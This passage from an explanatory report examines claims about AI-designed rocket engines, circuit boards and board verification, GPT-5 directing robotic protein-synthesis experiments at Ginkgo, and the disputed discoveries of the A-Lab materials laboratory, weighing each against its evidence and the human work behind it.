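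LEAP 71 (2024) reported that the first engine, which was 3D-printed in copper and burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, worked on the first attempt in June 2024. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), by the test stand's operator, Airborne Engineering, confirms a long burn at 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne.

The test also showed that the engine cooled better than expected. According to TCT Magazine's *LEAP71 successfully hot fire tests aerospike engine*, LEAP 71 responded by updating Noyron's thermal models and its design logic for the aerospike, a harder type of engine. In an aerospike, the exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell, so the spike sits in gas at 3,500 °C.

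Noyron designed the aerospike in about three weeks, and the engine fired successfully on 18 December 2024, according to Kowatek's *AI-designed, monolithic aerospike engine successfully hot-fired*. LEAP 71 says Noyron designed it autonomously. That may be true of the design work, but people had already prepared the software for this type of engine. The company's chief executive, Josefine Lissner, said in 3D ADEPT's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests 3D printed aerospike engine* that "we were able to extend Noyron's physics" to handle it.

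The company then took two methane engines with four times the thrust, 20 kilonewtons each, from requirements to a first firing in under three weeks, according to 3Printr's *LEAP 71 Fires 20 kN Methalox Engines from 3D Printing*. The engine with a conventional bell nozzle ran steadily and burned its fuel with more than 93 percent efficiency. The aerospike reached full pressure but fired only once because of startup problems, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 tests AI generated 20 kN methalox rocket engines*. LEAP 71 is using the results to refine startup and shutdown, and has already tested a better ignition system.

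The published accounts credit LEAP 71 with the changes made after each of these tests, and none describes Noyron working out what went wrong or rewriting its own rules. Correcting a rule still has an advantage over repairing a single engine, because the correction applies to every engine Noyron designs afterwards, but it does not always carry over to a new fuel. LEAP 71 told Davies, of TCT Magazine, that Noyron now gets kerosene engines right first time but was only "close" to doing so with methane.

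The three-week figure excludes the years spent writing the rules, and it has no direct baseline because no conventional team worked on the same engines. Faster design also would not shorten the steps that come after it. According to Aspire Space (2026), a LEAP 71 customer, LEAP 71's 200-kilonewton aerospike had to pass acceptance checks and be installed in a dedicated test stand before it could fire. Aspire Space planned the firings for later in 2026.

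### Quilter's Linux computer

A schematic shows which pins of a circuit connect to which. To turn it into a board, a designer has to place every part and route copper traces between them, on several layers, without any traces touching. Signals that leave a memory chip together must arrive together, so their traces have to match in length. Quilter's software uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to search for layouts that meet electrical and manufacturing rules.

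In Project Speedrun, Quilter used its layout software to recreate an existing computer based on a processor from the chip maker NXP. The computer has 843 components on two boards, a baseboard with the connectors and a small module with the processor and memory. Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) explains that the company kept NXP's schematic. An engineer fixed the positions of the connectors, drew a floor plan for the baseboard and specified the constraints.

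The software placed about 500 components on the baseboard and completed 98.4 percent of the routing in 27 hours. Another of its layouts was about 99 percent complete, but Quilter's engineers rejected it because fewer factories could make such fine traces.

The module needed much more human help, according to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). The team copied the position of every part from NXP's layout and routed some of the densest connections by hand. The software still completed only 60 to 70 percent of the routing in early runs. Staff ran it every night and improved its algorithms based on the results, until a 15-hour run reached 98.7 percent. That layout relied on traces 2 mil (0.05 mm) wide, compared with about 3.2 mil in NXP's human design, so the factory had to use a more advanced, slower process.

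People then spent 12 hours cleaning up the baseboard and 26.5 hours on the module. According to Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), they spent much of this time adjusting trace lengths. The software had not included signal delay in vias, the plated holes that carry signals between layers.

### The quoted 428 hours

For its baseline, Quilter asked professional designers to quote for laying out the same boards by hand. They estimated 238 hours for the baseboard and 190 for the module, or 428 in total. Dividing that by the 38.5 hours of clean-up gives the 11-fold acceleration reported in PCD&F's *Quilter AI tool lays out complete computer design in less than week*.

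A quote is a prediction, and a designer may add a margin in case the job goes badly. Quilter does not say how many designers quoted or exactly what their hours covered. The designers would presumably have had to place the parts on the module themselves, whereas Quilter copied that placement from NXP.

The 38.5 hours are also incomplete. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* calls them "end-to-end", but they exclude preparing the constraints, routing by hand and choosing among the layouts. If that work took another 40 hours and the quotes covered none of it, the advantage would fall from 11 times to about 5.5, which would still be a large saving. It is reasonable to leave out the nightly work on the algorithms if the next board doesn't need it. Quilter could show this by laying out another equally difficult board with the software unchanged.

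The announcement's "less than a week" covers the work from the schematic to the manufacturing files. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* (January 2026) applies the figure to everything from concept to a running computer. That cannot be right, because the manufacturer, Sierra Circuits, took three days to make the baseboard and three more to assemble it, and longer for the module.

### First boot

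The computer started on the first attempt. Its memory ran at full speed, and it handled a camera, a display and a network connection at once without crashing. These results all come from Quilter, whose *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) lists heat, radio interference, long-term reliability and the margin on fast signals among the tests still to do.

PCD&F reports that projects like this usually allow for three to five respins, or revised versions of the board. But Quilter had already built both boards from NXP's human-made layout, according to an earlier article by the company (Quilter, 2025). Those builds confirmed that the circuit worked, the files had converted properly and the parts were right, which removed several common causes of a respin before the AI's layout reached the factory.

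Sierra's engineers corrected other errors. They found 58 issues across the two boards, 18 of them gaps in the documentation, according to Quilter's *What It Took to Manufacture the First AI-Designed Computer* (2026). Mitra's *Case Study* (2026) describes some of the corrections. The specified copper was too thick for such narrow traces, a stray piece of trace connected to nothing, and some markings for pin 1 were in the wrong place. The stray trace came from converting NXP's files, not from the AI. Still, people had made two rounds of repairs to the boards before they booted. Quilter has published its software's raw layouts beside the final ones, so outsiders can check how much people changed.

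### Siemens' test of verification agents

Siemens's HyperLynx agents are meant to speed up the checking of circuit boards. They set up simulations, interpret the results and suggest repairs, while conventional physics software does the calculations. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN reported in November 2026 that, in a test on a design with 112 high-speed signal channels, the agents finished in a few hours what Siemens estimated would otherwise take three to four weeks. Siemens puts the speed-up at about 80 times.

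As with Quilter, the longer time in the comparison is an estimate. Siemens' own experts ran the test, and the company has no comparable measurements from customers. Siemens' David Wiens told ETN that the result cannot be generalised to all design work, because the benefit depends on how complex the design is and how much of the checking a company has already automated.

Wiens also said that a human expert may check only about 10 percent of a design today, choosing the riskiest parts. If checking time is proportional to the number of channels, checking a tenth of them would take an expert about two working days instead of three to four weeks. The agents would then be roughly 8 times as fast as the usual practice while checking ten times as much. For a company that now skips most of the checks, the main benefit might be fewer faulty boards.

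### How much a first success proves

Of the three objects, the ST5 antenna has the strongest evidence, since it had to survive a launch and then work in space. The layout of Quilter's computer works on a bench, but it has not yet been shown to last for years in a car.

One success is weak evidence of how often a system's designs will work. A system that gets only half its designs right would still succeed on its first attempt half the time. If the designs were independent, it would succeed five times in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵), so five straight successes would be much stronger evidence of a higher success rate. Quilter tested several copies of its boards, which makes it less likely that the result came from one unusually good unit, but the copies all share one design. Companies are also more likely to announce a first attempt that worked than one that failed.

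A design that works the first time also doesn't show whether the system can recover from a failure. Suppose Quilter's engineers had overlooked the delay in the vias and the memory had failed at full speed. Somebody would have had to trace the errors to the vias and correct the software's model of the board. Quilter could test whether its software can do this by building a board with such a fault, giving the software only the bench measurements, and checking whether its next layout works.

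## GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory: a loop with physical experiments

In summer 2025, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks began an experiment in which OpenAI's language model GPT-5 wrote recipes for making a protein, robots at Ginkgo's Boston laboratory mixed and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to write the next batch. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab* that the best recipe makes the protein for 40 percent less than the best published recipe. People also improved the laboratory's materials and methods during the experiment, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from GPT-5.

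### Making protein without living cells

Manufacturers usually make a protein such as insulin by putting its DNA into living cells and growing the cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, scientists instead break cells open, keep the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins, and mix this cell extract with DNA for whichever protein they want. This lets them try out new proteins quickly.

The mixture also needs amino acids (which make up proteins), a source of energy, salts, and buffers to keep its acidity steady. The best amount of one ingredient often depends on the others, so adjusting them one at a time can miss the best combination. Testing 20 ingredients at three amounts each would give about 3.5 billion recipes.

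The goal was to minimise the cost of each gram of protein:

cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein per litre

A cheaper ingredient can therefore make the protein more expensive if it lowers the yield. The benchmark came from Stanford bioengineer Michael Jewett's group. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 1,200 recipes and removed some of the expensive energy sources. Their best recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein, or $698 a gram. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of that cost, so cheaper versions of the other ingredients could save little more. Larger savings had to come from using less extract and DNA or getting more protein from them.

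### How one round worked

GPT-5 designed a whole plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each one held four copies of 78 recipes, and the remaining wells held controls and samples with a known amount of protein. GPT-5 wrote each design as a structured file that listed the volume of every ingredient.

A validation program then checked whether the robots could make the plate. For example, it rejected designs that used unavailable ingredients or volumes outside the permitted range. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 design twice as many plates as they needed because some failed this check.

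Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, which dispensed the ingredients and usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours. The test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so a machine could measure the yield by comparing each well's brightness with that of the known samples. The yields went back to GPT-5, which analysed them, recorded its observations and ideas in a laboratory notebook, and designed more plates.

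GPT-5 took about an hour to study the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The six rounds took six months, or about a month each, so the model's work was a tiny part of the schedule. If each round needed one such session, and a scientist would have taken a week to do the same work, using a scientist instead would have added only about six weeks to the project. The robots probably saved far more time by mixing the recipes.

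### Six rounds in six months

GPT-5 began with no example recipes and no data. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, told Scientific American that both teams were somewhat surprised that the first recipes made any protein.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 relied on its training alone | First measurements, with a lot of scatter |
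| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 | Lower costs, similar yields |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested | Lower costs, higher yields |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA, better extract, internet, computer, Olsen's paper, more data | A large improvement in both |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Much the same set-up as round 4 | Lower costs, higher yields |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs | Similar costs per litre, much higher yields |

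Smith and colleagues report 29,527 recipes in total for these 480 plates, although their counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. They also report 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates, which must include about 100 plates from outside the six rounds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the 36,000 figure for the six rounds alone.

Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, GPT-5 tried to shrink the fixed volume of buffer to make room for more ingredients, which made the total volume too large. Scientific American reports that GPT-5 set the amount of water to a negative number on what seems to be the same plate. On the other plate, a unit conversion error left only two sugars, glucose and ribose, in each well, and no protein formed.

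This error rate of less than 1 percent is for GPT-5 and the validation program combined. The program had already removed many bad designs, and people updated it after the first flawed plate to catch that mistake.

### Where the saving came from

The cheapest recipe costs $422 a gram and yields 3.04 grams per litre, 27 percent more than the benchmark's 2.39 grams. Smith and colleagues used the same prices as Olsen's group wherever they could, so cheaper suppliers do not explain the difference. Their published figures imply this breakdown:

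| | Olsen's recipe | GPT-5's cheapest recipe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell extract, share of volume | 30% | 25% |
| DNA concentration, nanomolar | 8.7 | 5 |
| Extract and DNA, cost per litre | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, cost per litre | about $145 | about $80 |
| Yield per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less extract and DNA, but GPT-5 did not choose those amounts, which the laboratory's protocol fixed for every recipe. If Olsen's recipe had kept its yield with these smaller amounts, its cost would have fallen to about $560 a gram, a drop equal to half of the total saving.

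The protein yield rose even with less extract and DNA, which could easily have lowered it. The increase could have come from GPT-5's choice of the other ingredients, Ginkgo's improved extract and DNA, or both.

The yields in the table come from 2 ml tubes that people filled by hand. Yields are much higher in tubes than in plates because more oxygen reaches the mixture. GPT-5's cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate, barely above the benchmark's estimated 0.25. Plate results predicted tube results imperfectly, much as simulations imperfectly predict physical tests. Of the six finalists that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest yield in plates ranked fifth on cost in tubes.

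Retesting the finalists in tubes also reduced selection bias. All six cost between $422 and $470 a gram, so the result does not depend on a single outlier.

Another finalist costs $430 a gram and does much better in plates, yielding 0.72 grams per litre, almost three times the benchmark. This could make it more useful to an automated laboratory than the cheapest recipe. The threefold figure is rough, however, because the standard deviation between copies was 0.38 grams per litre, more than half the average.

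### What people changed

Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced that the system had designed, run and learned from experiments "with minimal human involvement". Much of the work left to people was the declared manual work. The paper lists eight people who handled supplies and did the manual experiments, and six who monitored the laboratory remotely.

People also made the decisions that came before the loop. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz, in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (2026), that people chose the problem, the measure of success and the experimental limits. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols so GPT-5 could work on recipes instead of debugging laboratory software. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that Shetty and Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, stress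 that people still need to supply the right questions and constraints.

People made other changes after the loop had started, and these count as human interventions. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different yields, with a typical spread of more than 40 percent of the average on some plates. GPT-5 criticised this scatter in its notebook, but Ginkgo's staff worked out which liquids were causing it. They diluted some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, changed others so that solids would not settle out, and tested the new solutions by hand. The typical spread fell to 17 percent.

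New ingredients are a less clear case. GPT-5 suggested so many that the team asked it to rank them, then bought those that were commercially available. Buying the ingredients was manual work, but the list still depended on what people could find. They left out most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested because no supplier sold them.

After the third round, Ginkgo switched to a different DNA design for the test protein and improved its method for making cell extract. The team then gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data analysis software and Olsen's paper. GPT-5 also began receiving much more information about each experiment, including dispensing errors and how long each plate actually spent in the incubator.

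The team also changed how it selected plates. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. In the next two, the team picked at random from the designs that had passed validation. In the last, it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. The scoring in the first three rounds had no obvious benefit, since successful recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring plates.

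OpenAI lists the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and ingredient handling among the project's limitations. This describes the human role more accurately than "minimal human involvement", because some changes to the protocol or handling could have affected every later result.

### Crediting the fourth-round jump

Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the fourth round, right after the new DNA, the better extract, the new tools and Olsen's rival paper arrived. The better extract could have raised a recipe's yield even if GPT-5 had learned nothing. Olsen's paper gave GPT-5 a recipe close to the best known, so the model could have improved its designs without learning much from Ginkgo's experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab where GPT-5 calls the shots* also points out that the gains are hard to attribute because these changes overlapped.

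OpenAI says GPT-5 needed three rounds and two months to beat the benchmark once it had the paper and the tools. That account omits the new DNA and extract. It also counts the two months from about four months into the project, after GPT-5 had received results from more than 12,000 recipes.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-5 contributed good ideas of its own. Cells build RNA from molecules called nucleotide triphosphates, which are expensive. Much of Olsen's saving came from replacing them with cheaper monophosphates. Before it had seen the paper, GPT-5 proposed the same replacement, as well as potassium phosphate and ribose, which were also important in Olsen's recipe. It presumably drew on older research in its training data, as a human expert would.

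However, when GPT-5 first got its new ingredients, in the third round, it used them sparingly. Another ingredient, nicotinamide, was missing from its list of priorities but appears in Olsen's recipe and in all six of GPT-5's finalists. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature that GPT-5's recipe is "broadly similar" to his own and that it is difficult to know how much his group's work helped.

The team could have separated these causes within the fourth round. It could have grouped the changes into three bundles (the DNA and extract, Olsen's paper, and the tools and extra data) and tested all eight combinations of bundles present or absent. The round's 48 plates would have allowed six plates, or 468 recipes, for each combination. The results would also have shown whether the effect of one bundle depends on another, for example whether the paper helps only when GPT-5 has a computer to analyse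 it. A much smaller experiment would be to remake the best third-round recipes with the new DNA and extract, so that any increase in yield would come from the materials.

The fifth round is better evidence that GPT-5 learned from its results, because the set-up was much like the fourth round's and the recipes still improved. But the fifth round tried over 4,000 recipes, and even random changes to a good recipe will eventually produce a better one.

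GPT-5's conclusions about individual ingredients have a similar weakness. In the last round, recipes with spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without. GPT-5 attributed the difference to spermidine stabilising DNA, RNA and the machinery that builds proteins. But GPT-5 may have mostly added spermidine to recipes that were already good, which would produce a difference even if spermidine had no effect. Testing the same recipes with and without spermidine would show whether it raises the yield. Smith and colleagues consider GPT-5's explanations plausible but say further experiments are needed to test them.

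### The missing comparisons

Smith and colleagues took the $698 benchmark from Olsen's paper instead of remaking Olsen's recipe with Ginkgo's extract and DNA. If that recipe also yielded about 3 grams per litre with those materials, GPT-5's advantage in yield would disappear. Testing this would take little work compared with the 480 plates Ginkgo had already run.

The team also did not run a parallel search on the same robots using random recipes or a standard statistical method. Such methods already exist for this problem. In *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025) built an automated system that uses active learning, in which a program chooses experiments that are both informative and different from one another. Without a comparison of this kind, nobody can calculate an acceleration factor, which compares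 how many experiments two methods need to reach the same target. Olsen's search used 1,231 recipes and GPT-5's used about 24 times as many, so GPT-5's success may be due more to the number of experiments than to how they were chosen.

The project was also a single run. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes a stronger arrangement, in which four AI agents each tried to make the same enzyme withstand more heat and robots tested their designs. The agents searched in different ways, but all four quickly found heat-resistant enzymes.

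It is also uncertain how well GPT-5's recipes work for other proteins. Ginkgo tried one finalist on 12 of them, and only six were clearly visible on a gel, a standard test that separates proteins by size. A second test detected nine. Smith and colleagues conclude that some proteins may need their own recipes. Ginkgo didn't try Olsen's benchmark recipe on these proteins, so GPT-5's could be better or worse.

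Ginkgo Bioworks now sells a mixture based on the research, the *CFPS Economy kit*, and advertises over 40 percent more protein per dollar than with its standard kit. That amounts to a cost reduction of about 29 percent (1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.71), though the baseline is the standard kit rather than Olsen's recipe. The advertised yield is over 1 gram per litre, about a third of what the cheapest recipe achieved in tubes.

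### A working loop with human repairs

The experiment shows that a general-purpose language model can direct a long series of physical experiments. GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates that robots could make, received real measurements and used them to design more. That makes the loop "iterative" in Li and colleagues' sense.

Rapp and colleagues had already closed a physical loop with more specialised software. GPT-5 could also draw on general chemical knowledge, propose ingredients that were not on its list and explain its reasons in a notebook that people could read. The notebook drew attention to the scatter and led people to buy new ingredients.

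The loop was incomplete, however, because the team asked for the lowest possible cost without setting a figure that would count as success, and people fixed several physical problems. The results were also unusually easy to measure, because a brighter well contains more protein. Automated analysis is much less dependable when measurements are harder to interpret.

### A contest on the same robots

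Jewett objected that OpenAI had robots to run about 30,000 experiments, while students in his laboratory had done 1,231 by hand. He asked who would find the better recipe if both sides could use robots. 张 writes in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计，原定“人机大战”临时改赛制* that this question led to a contest at Ginkgo's laboratory.

The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest That Pits OpenAI Agents Against Humans* reports that Kelly had planned the contest for months as a match between a top scientist and OpenAI's latest models. Jewett was to face a team of only OpenAI agents. Shortly before the first round, due on 14 September 2026, Ginkgo opened the contest to any scientist because it did not want to add to researchers' anxiety about AI. Jewett had not yet confirmed that he would take part.

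The new schedule runs from mid-October to the end of the year. Each team submits recipes for three proteins, beginning with sfGFP, and Ginkgo's robots make them all. Teams choose from the same list of ingredients and may add up to ten of their own, without seeing the other side's choices. The later proteins are harder, and the judging will include whether they fold correctly.

Using the same robots for every team removes two of the main weaknesses of the original comparison, which relied on a benchmark from another laboratory and on different equipment. The comparison still won't measure what AI adds to ordinary research if the human teams also use AI. The original rules allowed Jewett to use any commercially available AI tool, while OpenAI could use models it had not released.

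Outside researchers could also pay Ginkgo's automated laboratory to make Olsen's recipe and GPT-5's finalists side by side, with the same extract and DNA. The laboratory opened to paying customers in March 2026, with prices starting at $39 a run, according to Scientific American.

OpenAI has since moved from designing recipes to designing proteins. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the models bind to five different targets.

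## A-Lab: an autonomous laboratory whose discoveries were disputed

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders, which are much harder to analyse than Ginkgo's glowing protein. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists replied that none of them was new. In January 2026, Nature published a correction that reduced the claim to 36 compounds out of 57, stopped calling them novel, and changed the paper's title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

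### From a computed target to a powder

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with calculated properties. Szymanski and colleagues looked for compounds that should be stable or very nearly stable but were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystals. Software removed those that would react with air. People then chose the final targets from the remaining 146, based on which starting powders were easy to get.

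For each target, a model trained on published syntheses suggested up to five recipes, largely by analogy. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, the closest match was a barium magnesium phosphate, so the model copied that recipe and replaced barium carbonate with nickel oxide. A second model predicted the furnace temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine.

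The machine used X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form repeating layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, so each compound produces its own pattern of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on where each kind of atom is in the crystal.

A neural network estimated what the powder contained by comparing the measured pattern with those of known compounds and of the target. Another program then carried out Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that such a mixture should produce and adjusts details such as the spacing and the proportions to match the measurement as closely as possible. A-Lab stopped working on a target once that compound made up more than half of the powder.

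### Revising a failed recipe

If the first recipes failed, the revision software looked for the reaction that had gone wrong. It had the robots heat the same ingredients to a lower temperature to see which compounds formed along the way. The synthesis can stall at some of these intermediates, because turning them into the target would release very little energy. The software then chose ingredients that should avoid forming them.

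This worked well for a calcium iron phosphate. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C they all formed the same two intermediates, which would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom when they reacted to form the target. The software tried two new combinations of ingredients, and one formed a different intermediate that would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom in its reaction to the target. At 1,000 °C, that recipe produced a powder that was 75 percent target.

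Of the 41 successes in the original paper, 35 came from the literature-based recipes. The other six, about one in seven of the total, came only after A-Lab used its loop to revise the recipes. Revision also raised the yield of three other targets.

People refilled the powders, cleaned sample holders and fixed mechanical faults, much of which would count as declared manual work. They also took over the analysis when the automatic fit was poor, which required them to judge whether a recipe had succeeded.

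### Ordered and disordered crystals

The main dispute is about how the atoms are arranged. In magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, the metal atoms occupy a regular grid, with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, so the nickel atoms repeat at fixed intervals. In a disordered crystal, the nickel atoms fill a random quarter of the same grid.

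The Materials Project predicted the ordered version, but Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the Berkeley team had made the disordered one, which belongs to a long-studied family of mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, which the measured pattern lacks.

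The width of the crystal's repeating unit also matches an ordinary mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the nickel content. The team's sample measured 4.203:

nickel share = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

About a quarter of the metal atoms were nickel, as intended. The sample had the right elements in the right proportions, but not in the predicted arrangement. (A-Lab's robots had failed to make this compound. People made it after the run by regrinding and reheating the powder.)

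The way the team chose targets made this mistake likely. Standard quantum calculations require a whole atom at every position, so they cannot easily represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. The Materials Project therefore lists ordered versions of compounds, even if only the disordered version forms in practice. A search for compounds missing from the ICSD will find ordered versions of known disordered crystals.

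X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish an ordered compound from its disordered counterpart. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and swapping them barely changes the diffraction pattern. A-Lab reported an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony, but Leeman and colleagues could explain its pattern with tin oxide and a disordered compound known since the 1980s. For another target, A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees, so they could not have recorded the peak at 9.3 degrees that would have revealed the ordering.

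### The critics' count

Leeman and colleagues, who work at Princeton University and University College London, examined 43 claimed compounds, the original 41 plus two that people had made afterwards. By the Berkeley team's own classification, seven of these were only partial successes, with the target making up less than half of the powder. The critics found at least one of four errors in 35 of the other 36:

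| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A fit too poor to show what the powder contained | 18 |
| A different structure used for the fit from the one predicted | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that other researchers had already reported | 3 |

The different structures came from the manual analysis. When a predicted structure fitted badly and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version. That is a reasonable way to find out what a powder contains. But if the goal was to make the predicted crystal, counting the disordered version as a success resembles lowering the van bracket's requirement after the bracket has cracked.

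Leeman and colleagues accept that three of the 58 targets were probably made as predicted, but other researchers had reported all three before A-Lab's paper came out. One of the three was the other compound that people made after the run. Only the calcium iron phosphate had convincing X-ray data, so the best-supported result came from A-Lab's revision step. That compound was also a reasonable target, because the report of a natural mineral with the same composition appeared only after the Berkeley team submitted its paper.

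The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. Showing that known compounds can explain a pattern does not prove that the target is absent, but it is enough to undermine a claim of discovery, because a new compound should explain the evidence better than known ones do.

### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group first replied that A-Lab did not meet human standards but offered "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The group also said that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab", meaning that they were absent from the data used to train its recipe models. Leeman and colleagues objected that readers would not understand "novel materials" that way.

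The correction, dated 19 January 2026, accepts much of the criticism about novelty but defends most of the syntheses:

| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Successes from literature-based recipes | 35 | 30 |
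| Successes only after revision | 6 | 6 |

Four of the five targets no longer counted as successes are now inconclusive, because known compounds could produce similar X-ray patterns. The fifth, a zinc chromium iron oxide, is no longer on the list of targets. Leeman and colleagues had identified it as a disordered compound described in 1970.

Szymanski and colleagues originally wrote that, to their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports. Their corrected supplement covers 42 compounds that A-Lab made or may have made, or that people made afterwards. For 38 of these, it lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound.

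The authors also say that they count a disordered version of a target as a success. They argue that computational searches commonly use ordered structures to stand in for materials that may turn out to be disordered. They reanalysed all the patterns by hand and report that, for each of the 36 successes, only a fit that includes the target is satisfactory. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected treating the ordered and disordered versions as equivalent, because ordering can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

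The corrected definition is sensible if the aim is to learn whether certain elements will combine into a certain framework, but it would not help someone who wanted the ordered crystal for its predicted properties. It also doesn't settle every disagreement. In the critics' fit for a barium zirconium tin oxide, the disordered version of the target made up only 21 percent of the powder, below A-Lab's own 50 percent threshold. The rest was another known compound and unreacted starting material.

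The authors still report a rate of more than two materials a day. They calculate it from the 17 days of laboratory work, excluding the later manual analysis, and they don't report how long a human team would take to attempt the same targets.

### A test step that accepts bad results

A-Lab's errors came from interpreting X-ray measurements of real powders, whereas designs tested only on a computer are affected by simulator errors. A loop can run with very little human help and still be wrong if its test step accepts bad results.

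The refinement program's training helps explain why. Szymanski and colleagues rewarded it for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns in as few steps as possible. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and evaluated it on three mixtures of two known compounds. This trained the program to improve a fit, but not to check whether a different set of compounds would fit just as well. A small mismatch can also hide a serious error, because one missing weak peak may barely change the overall score yet rule out the predicted ordering.

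A false success does more damage in a loop than in a single experiment. It stops the search, so the laboratory never tries the recipe that might have worked. It can also mislead later searches, because A-Lab chose new recipes using a shared list of 88 reactions it had observed. That list includes reactions that supposedly produced the barium zirconium tin oxide and a potassium manganese oxide, both of which Leeman and colleagues dispute.

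### The missing check and its cost

The easiest check would have been to search, before the experiments, for disordered compounds with the same composition as each target. This would have exposed most of the false claims of novelty. At an hour per target, it would have taken one chemist about a week and a half.

After each apparent success, someone independent of the loop should also have tried to explain the pattern using only known compounds. At two hours for each of the 41 claimed successes, an expert would need about two working weeks. If one person did this after the run, the project would take about a month instead of 17 days. If several people started as the results came in, it might take only a few extra days. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if human analysis is the slowest step.

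A-Lab's X-ray scans took eight minutes, while scans for careful analysis usually take 20 to 30. Rescanning the 41 apparent successes for 30 minutes each would have given better measurements and used only about 20 hours of machine time.

Software can now do part of the expert's job. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include several of A-Lab's developers, describes a program that searches through combinations of known compounds and reports every combination that fits well. If several do, it leaves the choice to experts or further measurements. The paper gives no typical running time, but each of A-Lab's furnace batches took about seven hours to heat, not counting cooling, so even an hour-long analysis could often run while the next batch was heating.

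Some cases need another kind of test. Measuring a powder's chemical composition can show whether an element is missing, but it gives only an average if the powder is a mixture, so the laboratory would first have to make purer samples. It also can't show whether a crystal is ordered or disordered, because both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutrons can sometimes distinguish atoms that X-rays can't, but they require a reactor or a particle accelerator, and waiting for a slot could take far longer than A-Lab's 17-day run. The team would need to wait only if it wanted to claim that it had made the ordered crystal.

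## Rentosertib: an AI-discovered drug in clinical trials

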